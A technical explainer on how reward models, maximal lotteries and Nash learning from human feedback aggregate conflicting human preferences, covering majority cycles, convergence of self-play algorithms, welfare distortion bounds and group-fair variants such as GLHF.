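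$$L(r)-L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,P_\phi\big)}_{\text{information lost by the features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big)}_{\text{disagreement the reward cannot fit}}$$

Each KL divergence compares two probabilities that y wins, and the averages are over pairs. The split is exact because the reward's prediction is the same for all pairs with the same features, so only their average win rate affects the fit.

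The paper illustrates the split with a majority cycle. Two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. The responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the reward model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish the first response from the third. Their opposite results against the second response average out to 50%, so the averaged preferences contain no cycle, and all of the excess loss comes from lost information. With both features, no information is lost, but no reward can fit a cycle. The best fit gives all three responses equal rewards, and all of the excess loss comes from disagreement.

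The total is 0.057 per pair in both cases. More generally, if richer features include the old ones and the reward can be any function of them, every earlier reward is still available, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. Richer features can increase the second term, but only if the first falls by at least as much.

This affects how to interpret the experiments, which used synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the information loss fell and the disagreement term rose, as predicted. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, which the paper presents as evidence that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one. When the features are nested, however, a rising total means that the fitted rewards were not the best available. In the DPO results, this happened because the policy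 stayed fixed while the dimension changed, so nothing was refitted. Richer features may still give worse results in practice, since real training doesn't find the optimum either, but the decomposition doesn't show that they do.

People can disagree in ways that no reward can fit, even without a cycle. In the running example, suppose the reward model's only input is whether an answer is short or long, which is the same for B and C. The fitted model puts A ahead of both by 0.20, and the excess loss, summed over the three pairs, is 0.69, all of it due to lost information about B and C. Adding formatting as a feature cuts the excess loss to 0.34, all of it now due to disagreement. The richer model fits people's choices better and respects their unanimous preference for B over C, but it ranks B first even though the majority prefers A.

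## Majority cycles and training towards an equilibrium

In the running example, some reward could agree with every majority, although the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't find it. No reward can do so when the majorities form a cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward that agreed with all three would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are the only obstacle when there are no ties. Without cycles, the majorities rank the responses, and any reward that decreases down the ranking agrees with every majority. They also prove that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a search for cycles only needs to check triples.

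The alternative to scoring each response separately is to find a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head comparison. A maximal lottery exists even when majority preferences form a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy towards one.

### How common cycles are

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the population holding each ranking at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and found a cycle about 6% of the time.

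In Liu and colleagues' main theorem, at least three annotators each independently draw a ranking of n responses, either uniformly at random or from a Luce model. The Luce model fills the ranking from the top, picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight λ. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that the annotators' majority preferences contain a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training cannot fully represent human preferences.

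A panel of annotators can have a majority cycle even when the population it is drawn from has none. Under the Luce model, a random annotator prefers y to z with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(z)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log λ. If the weights all differ, the population therefore has no cycle. The panel's cycles arise because a few people are asked about a great many responses, some of which are almost equally good. A cycle also does little harm if it involves only bad responses and some other response beats them all. Liu and colleagues therefore also study whether a Condorcet winner exists. For a panel of three, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, but this result also applies to the panel and not to the population.

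Nobody seems to have published the share of prompts on which human votes between language model responses form a cycle, and a raw count from the usual datasets would mostly measure noise. Three annotators who rank three responses at random produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time, and the figure is 25% if a different person labels each pair at random. The method in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) is better than a raw count. It splits comparison data into a part that a ranking can explain and a part made up of elementary cycles, then looks for a small set of cycles that accounts for the second part.

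Some published figures on cycles do not measure how often people's majority preferences are cyclic. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its voters were performance measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and a subject counted as cyclic if any three of the measures produced a cycle among any three models. This shows that the measures conflict, but it is not evidence about people's preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses four cyclic test sets of 216 to 363 cases, which its researchers built by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness.

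*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed a maximal lottery from a large set of human votes on LMArena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. The lottery consisted of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leaving ties aside, this happens only if that model is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other model by majority vote, so no majority cycle includes it. These votes compare models across many prompts, though, so responses to a single prompt could still form cycles.

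### Maximal lotteries

Let the margin M(y, z) be P(y over z) − P(z over y), which is positive if a majority prefers y. Imagine a game in which two players each pick a response and the second pays the first the margin between their picks. A maximal lottery is an optimal way to randomise in this game:

$$p^* \in \arg\max_p\,\min_q\; \sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z).$$

The two players are in the same position, so neither can guarantee an average margin above zero. Therefore p\* has an average margin of at least zero against every response and every mixture of responses.

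Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If all three responses have positive probability, each must tie with the lottery:

- against A, −0.2 p(B) + 0.2 p(C) = 0, so B and C are equally likely;
- against B, 0.2 p(A) − 0.4 p(C) = 0, so A is twice as likely as C.

The lottery therefore assigns probability 0.5 to A and 0.25 each to B and C. The Borda rule would rank B first because B has the highest average win rate, 55%, even though 60% of people prefer A to B.

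In a three-way cycle, a maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If A's support against B rises from 60% to 70%, A's probability can therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.4, while C's rises to 0.4. This violates monotonicity, which requires that gaining support never lower a response's probability.

In the running example, A beats both B and C with 55% of the vote. Any lottery that gives probability to B or C has a negative margin against A, so the maximal lottery is A with certainty.

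Khalaf and colleagues trace the lottery to Germain Kreweras, who first proposed it, and Peter Fishburn, who later studied its properties. Others have rediscovered it several times, including in research on dueling bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Researchers in that field call the lottery the "von Neumann winner", after John von Neumann, whose minimax theorem guarantees that it exists.

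### The axioms that maximal lotteries satisfy and fail

A maximal lottery always gives a Condorcet winner probability one. If everyone prefers y to z, z gets probability zero, because moving its probability to y would make the lottery do better against z and no worse against any other response. If the same lottery is maximal for two groups of people, it is also maximal for the groups combined. Adding an exact clone of a response only splits that response's probability between the copies. According to Khalaf and colleagues, no deterministic rule can combine properties as demanding as the last two.

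The result also stays the same when weaker clones are added, which do no better than the original against any opponent. Khalaf and colleagues prove this for a generalisation of maximal lotteries, and their argument also works for ordinary maximal lotteries. In the running example, C is a weaker clone of B because it does as well as B against A and loses to B. The maximal lottery therefore picks A with or without C, while adding C changes the Borda winner.

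Approximate clones can still change the result if they do slightly better than the original against some opponent. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and 51% of people prefer A to B, so A gets probability one. A developer then adds B′, a near-copy of B, and 51% of people prefer B′ to A, while 51% prefer B to B′. The three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, and A's probability drops to a third, even though all of B′'s win rates are within two percentage points of B's.

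Small changes in the population can have equally large effects. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. The first group also prefers model 1 to model 3 by 0.6, while the second prefers model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If the first group makes up 49% of the population, the maximal lottery picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of about 49.5% each. If it makes up 51%, the lottery always picks model 1.

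*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which introduced NLHF, argues that the NLHF solution is less sensitive to the makeup of the population than a reward model's. In its example, three groups of people each have a strong preference about one pair of responses, and together these preferences form a cycle. When the group sizes shift slightly around one third, the equilibrium also shifts slightly, but a policy that maximises the fitted reward switches from one response to another. The equilibrium moves smoothly as long as every majority keeps its direction, but it can jump when one reverses.

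### Preference models that allow cycles

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the share of people who prefer the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to say which of two answers it prefers and training it further on human comparisons. Because the preference model scores pairs of responses, it can represent a cycle.

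A preference model also avoids the Bradley-Terry fit's dependence on which pairs of responses developers sampled. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output for a pair is the true win rate, however often other pairs appeared. With limited data, it will still be more accurate on the kinds of pairs that were most common in its training data.

*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce intransitive preferences. Fitting one free Bradley-Terry reward per response is a concave problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck at an inferior solution, but a model that can represent cycles lacks that guarantee. In the paper's own model, each item has a score on several dimensions, the items are compared separately and noisily on each dimension, and the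 item that wins on most dimensions wins overall. Three dimensions are enough to reproduce any win rates among three items.

Running a preference model also takes more computation. Ten responses need ten reward scores but have 45 pairs to compare.

### What NLHF aims for

Write P(π over π′) for the probability that a random person prefers a response sampled from π to one sampled from π′. NLHF looks for the policy

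$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching policy. Margins are just win rates rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so for a single prompt the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, both players also pay a KL penalty of weight τ for leaving the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium. Applying the formula for the KL-regularised optimum to each player shows that it satisfies

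$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \text{ over } \pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

The equilibrium policy has the same form as the policy from standard training, but a response's reward is its win rate against the equilibrium policy itself, so the reward changes when that policy changes.

The penalty weakens the link with majorities. Solving the equation for the running example with a uniform reference policy gives the following probabilities.

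| KL weight τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |

B does better than A when C has more than 10% of the probability, the same threshold as in online training with fresh comparisons. A's advantage depends on C becoming rare, which a strong penalty prevents. Values of τ are not directly comparable between the two methods, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while rewards are unbounded. Still, at τ = 0.1 the Bradley-Terry policy chose B more than 99% of the time.

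### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, repeats three steps, with a step size η:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by taking a weighted geometric mean, with weight 1 − ητ on the current policy and ητ on the reference.
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each response by the exponential of η times that win rate, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

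With step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and after about 8 million at τ = 0.01. It applies to the last policy, which is the one a developer wants to deploy, and assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response.

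Applying this to a language model requires an approximation. The model samples one response from its current policy and one from the mixture, the preference model compares them, and a policy-gradient step makes the first response more likely if it is preferred. The share of the reference policy in the mixture is a fixed number between 0, where the model plays against itself, and 1, where it learns to beat the reference policy.

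### Self-play and why it can circle

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play preference optimisation (SPPO). In each round, the current policy samples several responses to every prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then fits the new policy so that log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) is close to η times the amount by which y's estimated win rate exceeds one half. An exact fit would multiply each response's probability by exp(ηW(y)) before rescaling, where W(y) is its win rate against the current policy.

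The guarantee for this kind of update covers the average of all the policies produced along the way. The last policy may be far from the equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium p\* gives every response positive probability, as in the three-way cycle above. Every response then ties with p\*, so the average of W under p\* is one half. The average of W under the current policy π is also one half, because a policy ties with itself. For an exact update,

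$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_{\text{new}})-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi)=\log\sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\eta W(y)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\;\ge\;0.$$

The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. So exact self-play never moves the policy closer to such an equilibrium, and it moves the policy away unless the policy is already in balance. When the policy gives A too much probability, C gains, then B gains against C, and then A recovers. Deploying the average policy would mean keeping every past model and picking one at random for each answer. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls storing every model impractical for large networks.

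Self-play converges to a Condorcet winner if there is one, but this may take many updates. In the running example, with η = 1, exact win rates and a uniform start, B gains on A at first because its win rate against C is so high. B's probability reaches 55%, and A takes the lead only at the 16th update.

An urn process works similarly but needs no preference model. In Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt's version, an urn contains balls labelled with the options. In each round, a random voter compares two balls drawn from the urn, and the losing ball takes the winner's label. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears permanently. Over many rounds, the distribution of winners approximates a maximal lottery. On average, an option's share of the urn grows in proportion to its margin against the current contents, as in self-play with small steps. Benjamin Heymann's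 *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025) extends the process so that the resulting lottery can depend on the user's context.

### Direct Nash optimisation

Rosset and colleagues introduced direct Nash optimisation (DNO) in 2024. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues explain it and test it independently in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). In theory, each round computes every response's win rate against the current policy and trains the next policy to match the differences between these win rates, using a loss like DPO's. As in SPPO, the average of the policies converges.

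The practical version has three steps:

1. Sample several responses per prompt, add one from a stronger teacher model, and have an annotator model score them all against a rubric.
2. Keep pairs whose scores differ by a wide margin, and mix in some pairs from earlier rounds.
3. Train on these pairs with DPO, using the current policy as the reference.

Tsai and colleagues note that the convergence guarantee does not carry over to this version. The version has also lost much of its connection with cycles, because a response's rubric score doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. If the annotator scores consistently, the preferences in the training data are transitive, and the method is close to iterated DPO on an ordinary reward.

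### Algorithms whose last policy converges

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the optimistic multiplicative weights update, one of several newer algorithms that aim to make the last policy converge. Each round takes a provisional step using the previous round's win rates, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using win rates against the provisional policy. This lookahead damps the circling. After an initial period, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, even without a KL penalty in the game.

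Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible response positive probability. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which can produce endless responses that everybody dislikes. It fails in the running example, where the only equilibrium is A. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues covers games with a single equilibrium, but its bounds can be exponentially worse. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two options per player.

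| Method | Opponent in each update | What provably converges |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Last policy, to the equilibrium with a KL penalty |
| SPPO | Current policy | Average policy |
| DNO, theoretical version | Current policy | Average policy |
| Optimistic update | Provisional next policy | Last policy, if some equilibrium uses every response |

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption that each response has its own adjustable probability, and proves that the last policy converges with high probability for a stabilised form of self-play on parametrised policies. Exploration is another problem, because a policy that learns only from its own samples may rarely try a good answer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the losses standard iterative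 NLHF accumulates while learning can grow exponentially in 1/τ. Its algorithm removes the exponential term by adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the training objective and exploring with an adversarial policy.

### Experimental results

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, which gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the mixture, beat a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with the RLHF model, and a model trained only to beat the starting policy won 14.8%. That last model beat even the starting policy less often than Nash-MD did (94% versus 98%), so the results partly reflect how well each run trained. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend to show that one method is superior, since the RLHF and NLHF models learned from different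 models of preference.

The results include a majority cycle. A policy averaged over training beat the RLHF model, the RLHF model beat the self-play model, and the self-play model beat the averaged policy. Each won its matchup only about 51% of the time, so noise could easily explain the cycle.

Later experiments mostly use AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. Using 60,000 prompts and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 28.5% starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 38.8% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the DNO experiments of Tsai and colleagues, three rounds of training raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. Each of these DNO figures comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both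 teacher and judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges strongly favour models trained on the judge's own output.

DNO's ablations suggest that its gains depend more on which pairs it trains on than on the number of samples per prompt. Leaving out the teacher's responses or the earlier pairs, or accepting only pairs that the teacher's response won, lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of samples per prompt between one and seven changed it by at most 2.1 points.

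None of this shows that the game itself helps. A good reward model would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent, and these benchmarks don't test what a model does when people's preferences form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also mention that SimPO, which assumes a Bradley-Terry reward, took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. That is 6 points more than SPPO achieved with the same starting model, although the two methods used different training data.

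### Which payoffs respect majorities

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the win rate t as the game's payoff with a function Ψ(t) and studies which functions preserve two properties. Condorcet consistency requires the policy to give a Condorcet winner all the probability. Smith consistency extends this to cases with no Condorcet winner by requiring the policy to choose only from the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. The results for both properties assume no ties and no KL penalty.

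Condorcet consistency holds if and only if

$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t\ge\tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12 .$$

The payoff function Ψ doesn't have to be increasing. If Ψ is continuous at ½, Smith consistency holds if and only if Ψ also satisfies Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t. This means that one player's gain relative to the payoff for a tie must equal the other player's loss. For example, squaring the win rates preserves Condorcet consistency but not Smith consistency.

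Both the plain win rate and the log odds log(t/(1 − t)) meet both conditions. If the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal the reward gap, so the game with log-odds payoffs has the same solution as ordinary reward maximisation. If they don't, the game's solution still includes only members of the Smith set, while the Bradley-Terry fit may favour an option outside it. In the running example, the Smith set contains only A, but the fit ranks B highest.

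The conditions don't determine the exact probabilities. In the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, A's probability is 50% under the win-rate payoff, 51% under log odds, and one third under a payoff that depends only on which option wins each majority. All three satisfy Smith consistency. The theorem doesn't cover the last payoff, which isn't continuous at one half, but Shi and colleagues prove its consistency separately.

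Shi and colleagues treat the errors of a learned preference model as another choice of Ψ, and conclude that game-based training is robust because a Condorcet winner still wins as long as the model gets the direction of every majority right. But the direction is hard to learn when opinion is nearly even. If a preference model estimated A's win rate against B in the running example at 0.49 instead of 0.55, B would get all the probability. Shi and colleagues also warn that the estimates of several preference models in use depend on the order in which the two responses are presented. A's win rate against B and B's win rate against A then don't add up to one, and the policy may choose responses outside the Smith set.

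### Winner takes all, and drawing lots

Liu and colleagues present NLHF as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes several responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that response, even if only 51% of people prefer it to each alternative. In the running example, it is the answer that 45% of people rank last. Liu and colleagues argue that this case is rare because Condorcet winners become unlikely as the number of responses grows, but, as with cycles, their proof covers small panels. In a large population that follows their Luce model with distinct weights, there is always a Condorcet winner.

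When the equilibrium mixes, its probabilities come from the margins and needn't match the share of people who favour each response. It can also leave out members of the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle and the only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff can make the equilibrium match a chosen target distribution in general.

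A majoritarian can accept all this, because someone has to lose when a model gives everyone the same answer, and siding with the larger group in each head-to-head contest is a familiar standard. Halpern and colleagues also note that NLHF achieves optimal guarantees for average welfare. A developer who wants compromise answers will still prefer the Borda rule, which chooses B.

A random answer is also hard to explain to the person who receives it. In the cycle above, a quarter of users would get C, although 70% of people prefer B to C. The lottery is unbeaten only on average, before the draw. Whichever answer is drawn, a majority would prefer a particular other answer. Two people who ask the same question can also get conflicting advice purely by chance.

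Language models already sample their answers, and few users would mind randomness in a poem or a choice of tone. Randomness is harder to defend in medical or legal advice, because a user can reasonably ask why they got one answer and not another. But always giving the same answer also needs a justification, because every answer in a three-way cycle loses to another by majority, and the developer would overrule that majority every time.

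## Average welfare and fairness between groups

In the running example, NLHF with little regularisation leads to response A, and standard training leads to response B. Which response is better for people on average depends on how much each group cares, which a ranking doesn't record. Suppose each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response. The table gives one set of utilities for the majority and two alternative sets for the minority, one for strong feelings and one for mild feelings.

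| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (55%) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minority (45%), strong feelings | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minority (45%), mild feelings | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average if the minority's feelings are strong | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| Average if the minority's feelings are mild | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Suppose a majority prefers A to B and a minority prefers B to A. B is best on average if the minority feels strongly enough, and A is best if it doesn't. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases, so noiseless comparisons can't show which option is best on average, even if every person compares every pair.

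One could rule out mild preferences by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. That treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, which is a moral decision, not a finding from the data. Rescaling also doesn't determine the utility of the middle response, B, which is best on the new scale only if the majority places it more than 18% of the way up from C to A.

Noisy answers contain more information than noiseless ones, because people are less consistent when they care less. Suppose each person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's utility and β is the annotator precision. At β = 4, majority members pick A over B 88% of the time. Minority members pick A 2% of the time if their feelings are strong and 23% if they are mild, so A's overall win rate against B is 49% in the first case and 59% in the second. NLHF and the Bradley-Terry fit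 both put the better response first, which is B in the first case and A in the second. At β = 5 there is less noise, and A wins 51% of comparisons with B even when the minority feels strongly, so NLHF picks the worse response.

### Distortion

Noise doesn't solve the problem in general. Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates reliably identify the response with the highest average utility only if the probability of preferring a response rises linearly with the utility difference. The logistic curve flattens out, so someone who cares ten times as much has less than ten times the effect on the win rate.

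Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare this can cost. Let W(π) be the population's average utility under policy π. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half of the achievable welfare. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

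$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is about 1.1 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

The proof uses a population in which each response has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. At β = 5, just under 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but the data contains no information about which response is special. If the list of responses is long, any method will almost always pick one of the others, which lowers average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

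Asking each person for several comparisons avoids this bound only for methods that can overrule majorities. If the minority is very slightly smaller, the special response loses to every other response by majority vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds for any method that gives such a response a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses, however many comparisons each person makes. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries meet this condition.

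### Bounding the logistic curve with straight lines

NLHF attains the lower bound exactly. The proof replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines. One is the tangent at zero, which has slope L = 1/4. The other joins the curve's midpoint to its value at β, the largest possible argument, and has slope ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. For positive arguments the curve lies between these lines, and for negative arguments the picture is reversed. Since utilities are never negative and ℓ is at most L, every person satisfies

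$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(y)-u(z))\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(L\,u(y)-\ell\,u(z)\big).$$

The right side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over people gives the same inequality with the win rate on the left and the average utilities W(y) and W(z) on the right.

The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every opposing policy, including the one with the highest average utility, π_best. For that pair, the averaged inequality gives 0 ≤ L·W(π_NLHF) − ℓ·W(π_best), so W(π_best)/W(π_NLHF) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound. The argument also holds under a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, because the best policy within the limit is one of the opponents. With a KL penalty instead, the guarantee covers every policy whose divergence from the reference is no larger than the NLHF policy's.

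With no KL limit, standard training picks the Borda winner. The bound on its welfare uses the inequality twice, to compare the winner with the average sampled response and with the best response. The resulting upper bound on distortion is (L/ℓ)², or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least about β, twice that of NLHF. DPO has the same distortion as standard training in their model.

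### Standard training near a reference policy

A KL limit can make standard training exponentially worse in β. The following example, with β = 5, uses the construction of Gölz and colleagues. Suppose 97% of the population value response F at 0.2, G at 0 and H at 1, while the other 3% value G at 1 and both F and H at 0. H makes up 148 of every 150 responses sampled for comparison, so the fitted ranking of F and G depends almost entirely on how each does against H. G beats H 3.6% of the time and F beats H only 3.2% of the time, because the minority almost always picks G over H. The fit therefore ranks G above F, although people prefer F to G 71% of the time.

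Without a KL limit this wouldn't matter, because the policy would choose H. But suppose the reference policy is split evenly between F and G and almost never produces H. Under a moderate KL limit, the policy can then move nearly all its probability to F or to G, but it can't make H common. Standard training chooses G, with an average utility of 0.03, when F would have given 0.194, which is 6.5 times as much. In the corresponding example at β = 10, the factor is about 500.

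The example relies on comparisons with a response that the model rarely gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show that this mismatch between the comparison data and the model's own responses causes the exponential loss. They study standard training in which extreme rewards are clipped before the policy is optimised. In a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the log ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order β, as for NLHF. They conclude that standard training doesn't usually break down merely because users have diverse preferences.

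This result is reassuring about much of ordinary practice. In the basic procedure, developers sample the compared responses from the model that then serves as the reference, so the mismatch is small. The result is less reassuring when developers reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training can be unlimited, even at a fixed β, if developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing each independently, while NLHF keeps its guarantee. They point out that Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena, fits a Bradley-Terry model to votes and deliberately oversamples new and highly ranked models. Its top model could therefore be far less useful on average than another listed model, though the theorem doesn't show that this has happened.

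### How much the bounds promise

The bounds cover one prompt at a time, so they leave out errors in generalising from one prompt to another. They also assume that the policy can give any distribution over responses and that everyone answers with the same β. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6, and NLHF guarantees a distortion of at most 2.3. Gölz and colleagues call this quite reasonable for a worst case. More careful annotators weaken the guarantee, because their answers reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

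The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. When the minority in the running example feels strongly, B's average utility is 1.32 times A's. Adding 1 to every utility reduces this ratio to 1.11, even though it doesn't change anyone's preferences or the differences in utility between responses.

A rule with a better worst case can still give a worse result for some populations. With noiseless answers, NLHF chooses A and the Borda rule chooses B. Welfare is higher under B if the minority feels strongly and higher under A if it doesn't. The welfare argument for NLHF is that its possible losses are smaller, which matters most to a developer who knows little about the population or can't control which responses are compared.

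### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Average welfare can be high even when a particular group fares badly. A developer who knows which group each user belongs to, and may give different groups different answers, can address this by running NLHF separately for each group. This fails when groups overlap, because a user who is young, a parent and an expert belongs to three groups but can receive only one distribution over responses. Treating every combination of K groups separately could require 2^K training runs, many with hardly any data.

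Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, solve this with an algorithm called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted average of their groups' lotteries. After a user compares two responses, the algorithm updates only that user's groups, moving their lotteries towards the winner and raising the weight of any group whose lottery would have done better than the average. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

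The GLHF policy comes with a proof that, with high probability, no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats it by much on average in any group. After T comparisons, the margin for a group with population share p shrinks roughly as 1/√(Tp) and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Applying the straight-line argument inside each group gives every group the NLHF distortion bound at once, measured against that group's own best lottery.

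The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If they share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the running example, a system that could tell the two groups apart would give A to the majority and B to the minority with strong feelings. Average utility would be 1, compared with 0.725 for the best single answer.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They rescaled the ratings to serve as utilities, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and measured welfare using held-out people's ratings. The six overlapping groups were everyone and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

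| Method | Average distortion of the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Choosing a coffee uniformly at random | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

These results are for noiseless comparisons, where the theory gives no finite worst-case bound. With noise at β = 4, the figures were 1.09 for GLHF with all the groups and 1.27 for NLHF. The two methods that gave everyone the same lottery raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, so they did worse than random choice on this measure.

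Most of GLHF's advantage comes from the fact that it can serve different people different coffees, since the same algorithm with a single group did about as badly as NLHF. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory because they chose the groups by judgement, partly using a reserved sample of the data, and had already seen the coffee data. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for random choice. Random choice was a much weaker baseline in this study because two of the six explanations were factually wrong.

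### Putting the worse-off first

When everyone must get the same policy, a developer may care about more than average welfare. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect the worst-off group. According to Gölz and colleagues, the method clusters annotators by their preferences, fits a reward model for each cluster, and trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the clusters' rewards.

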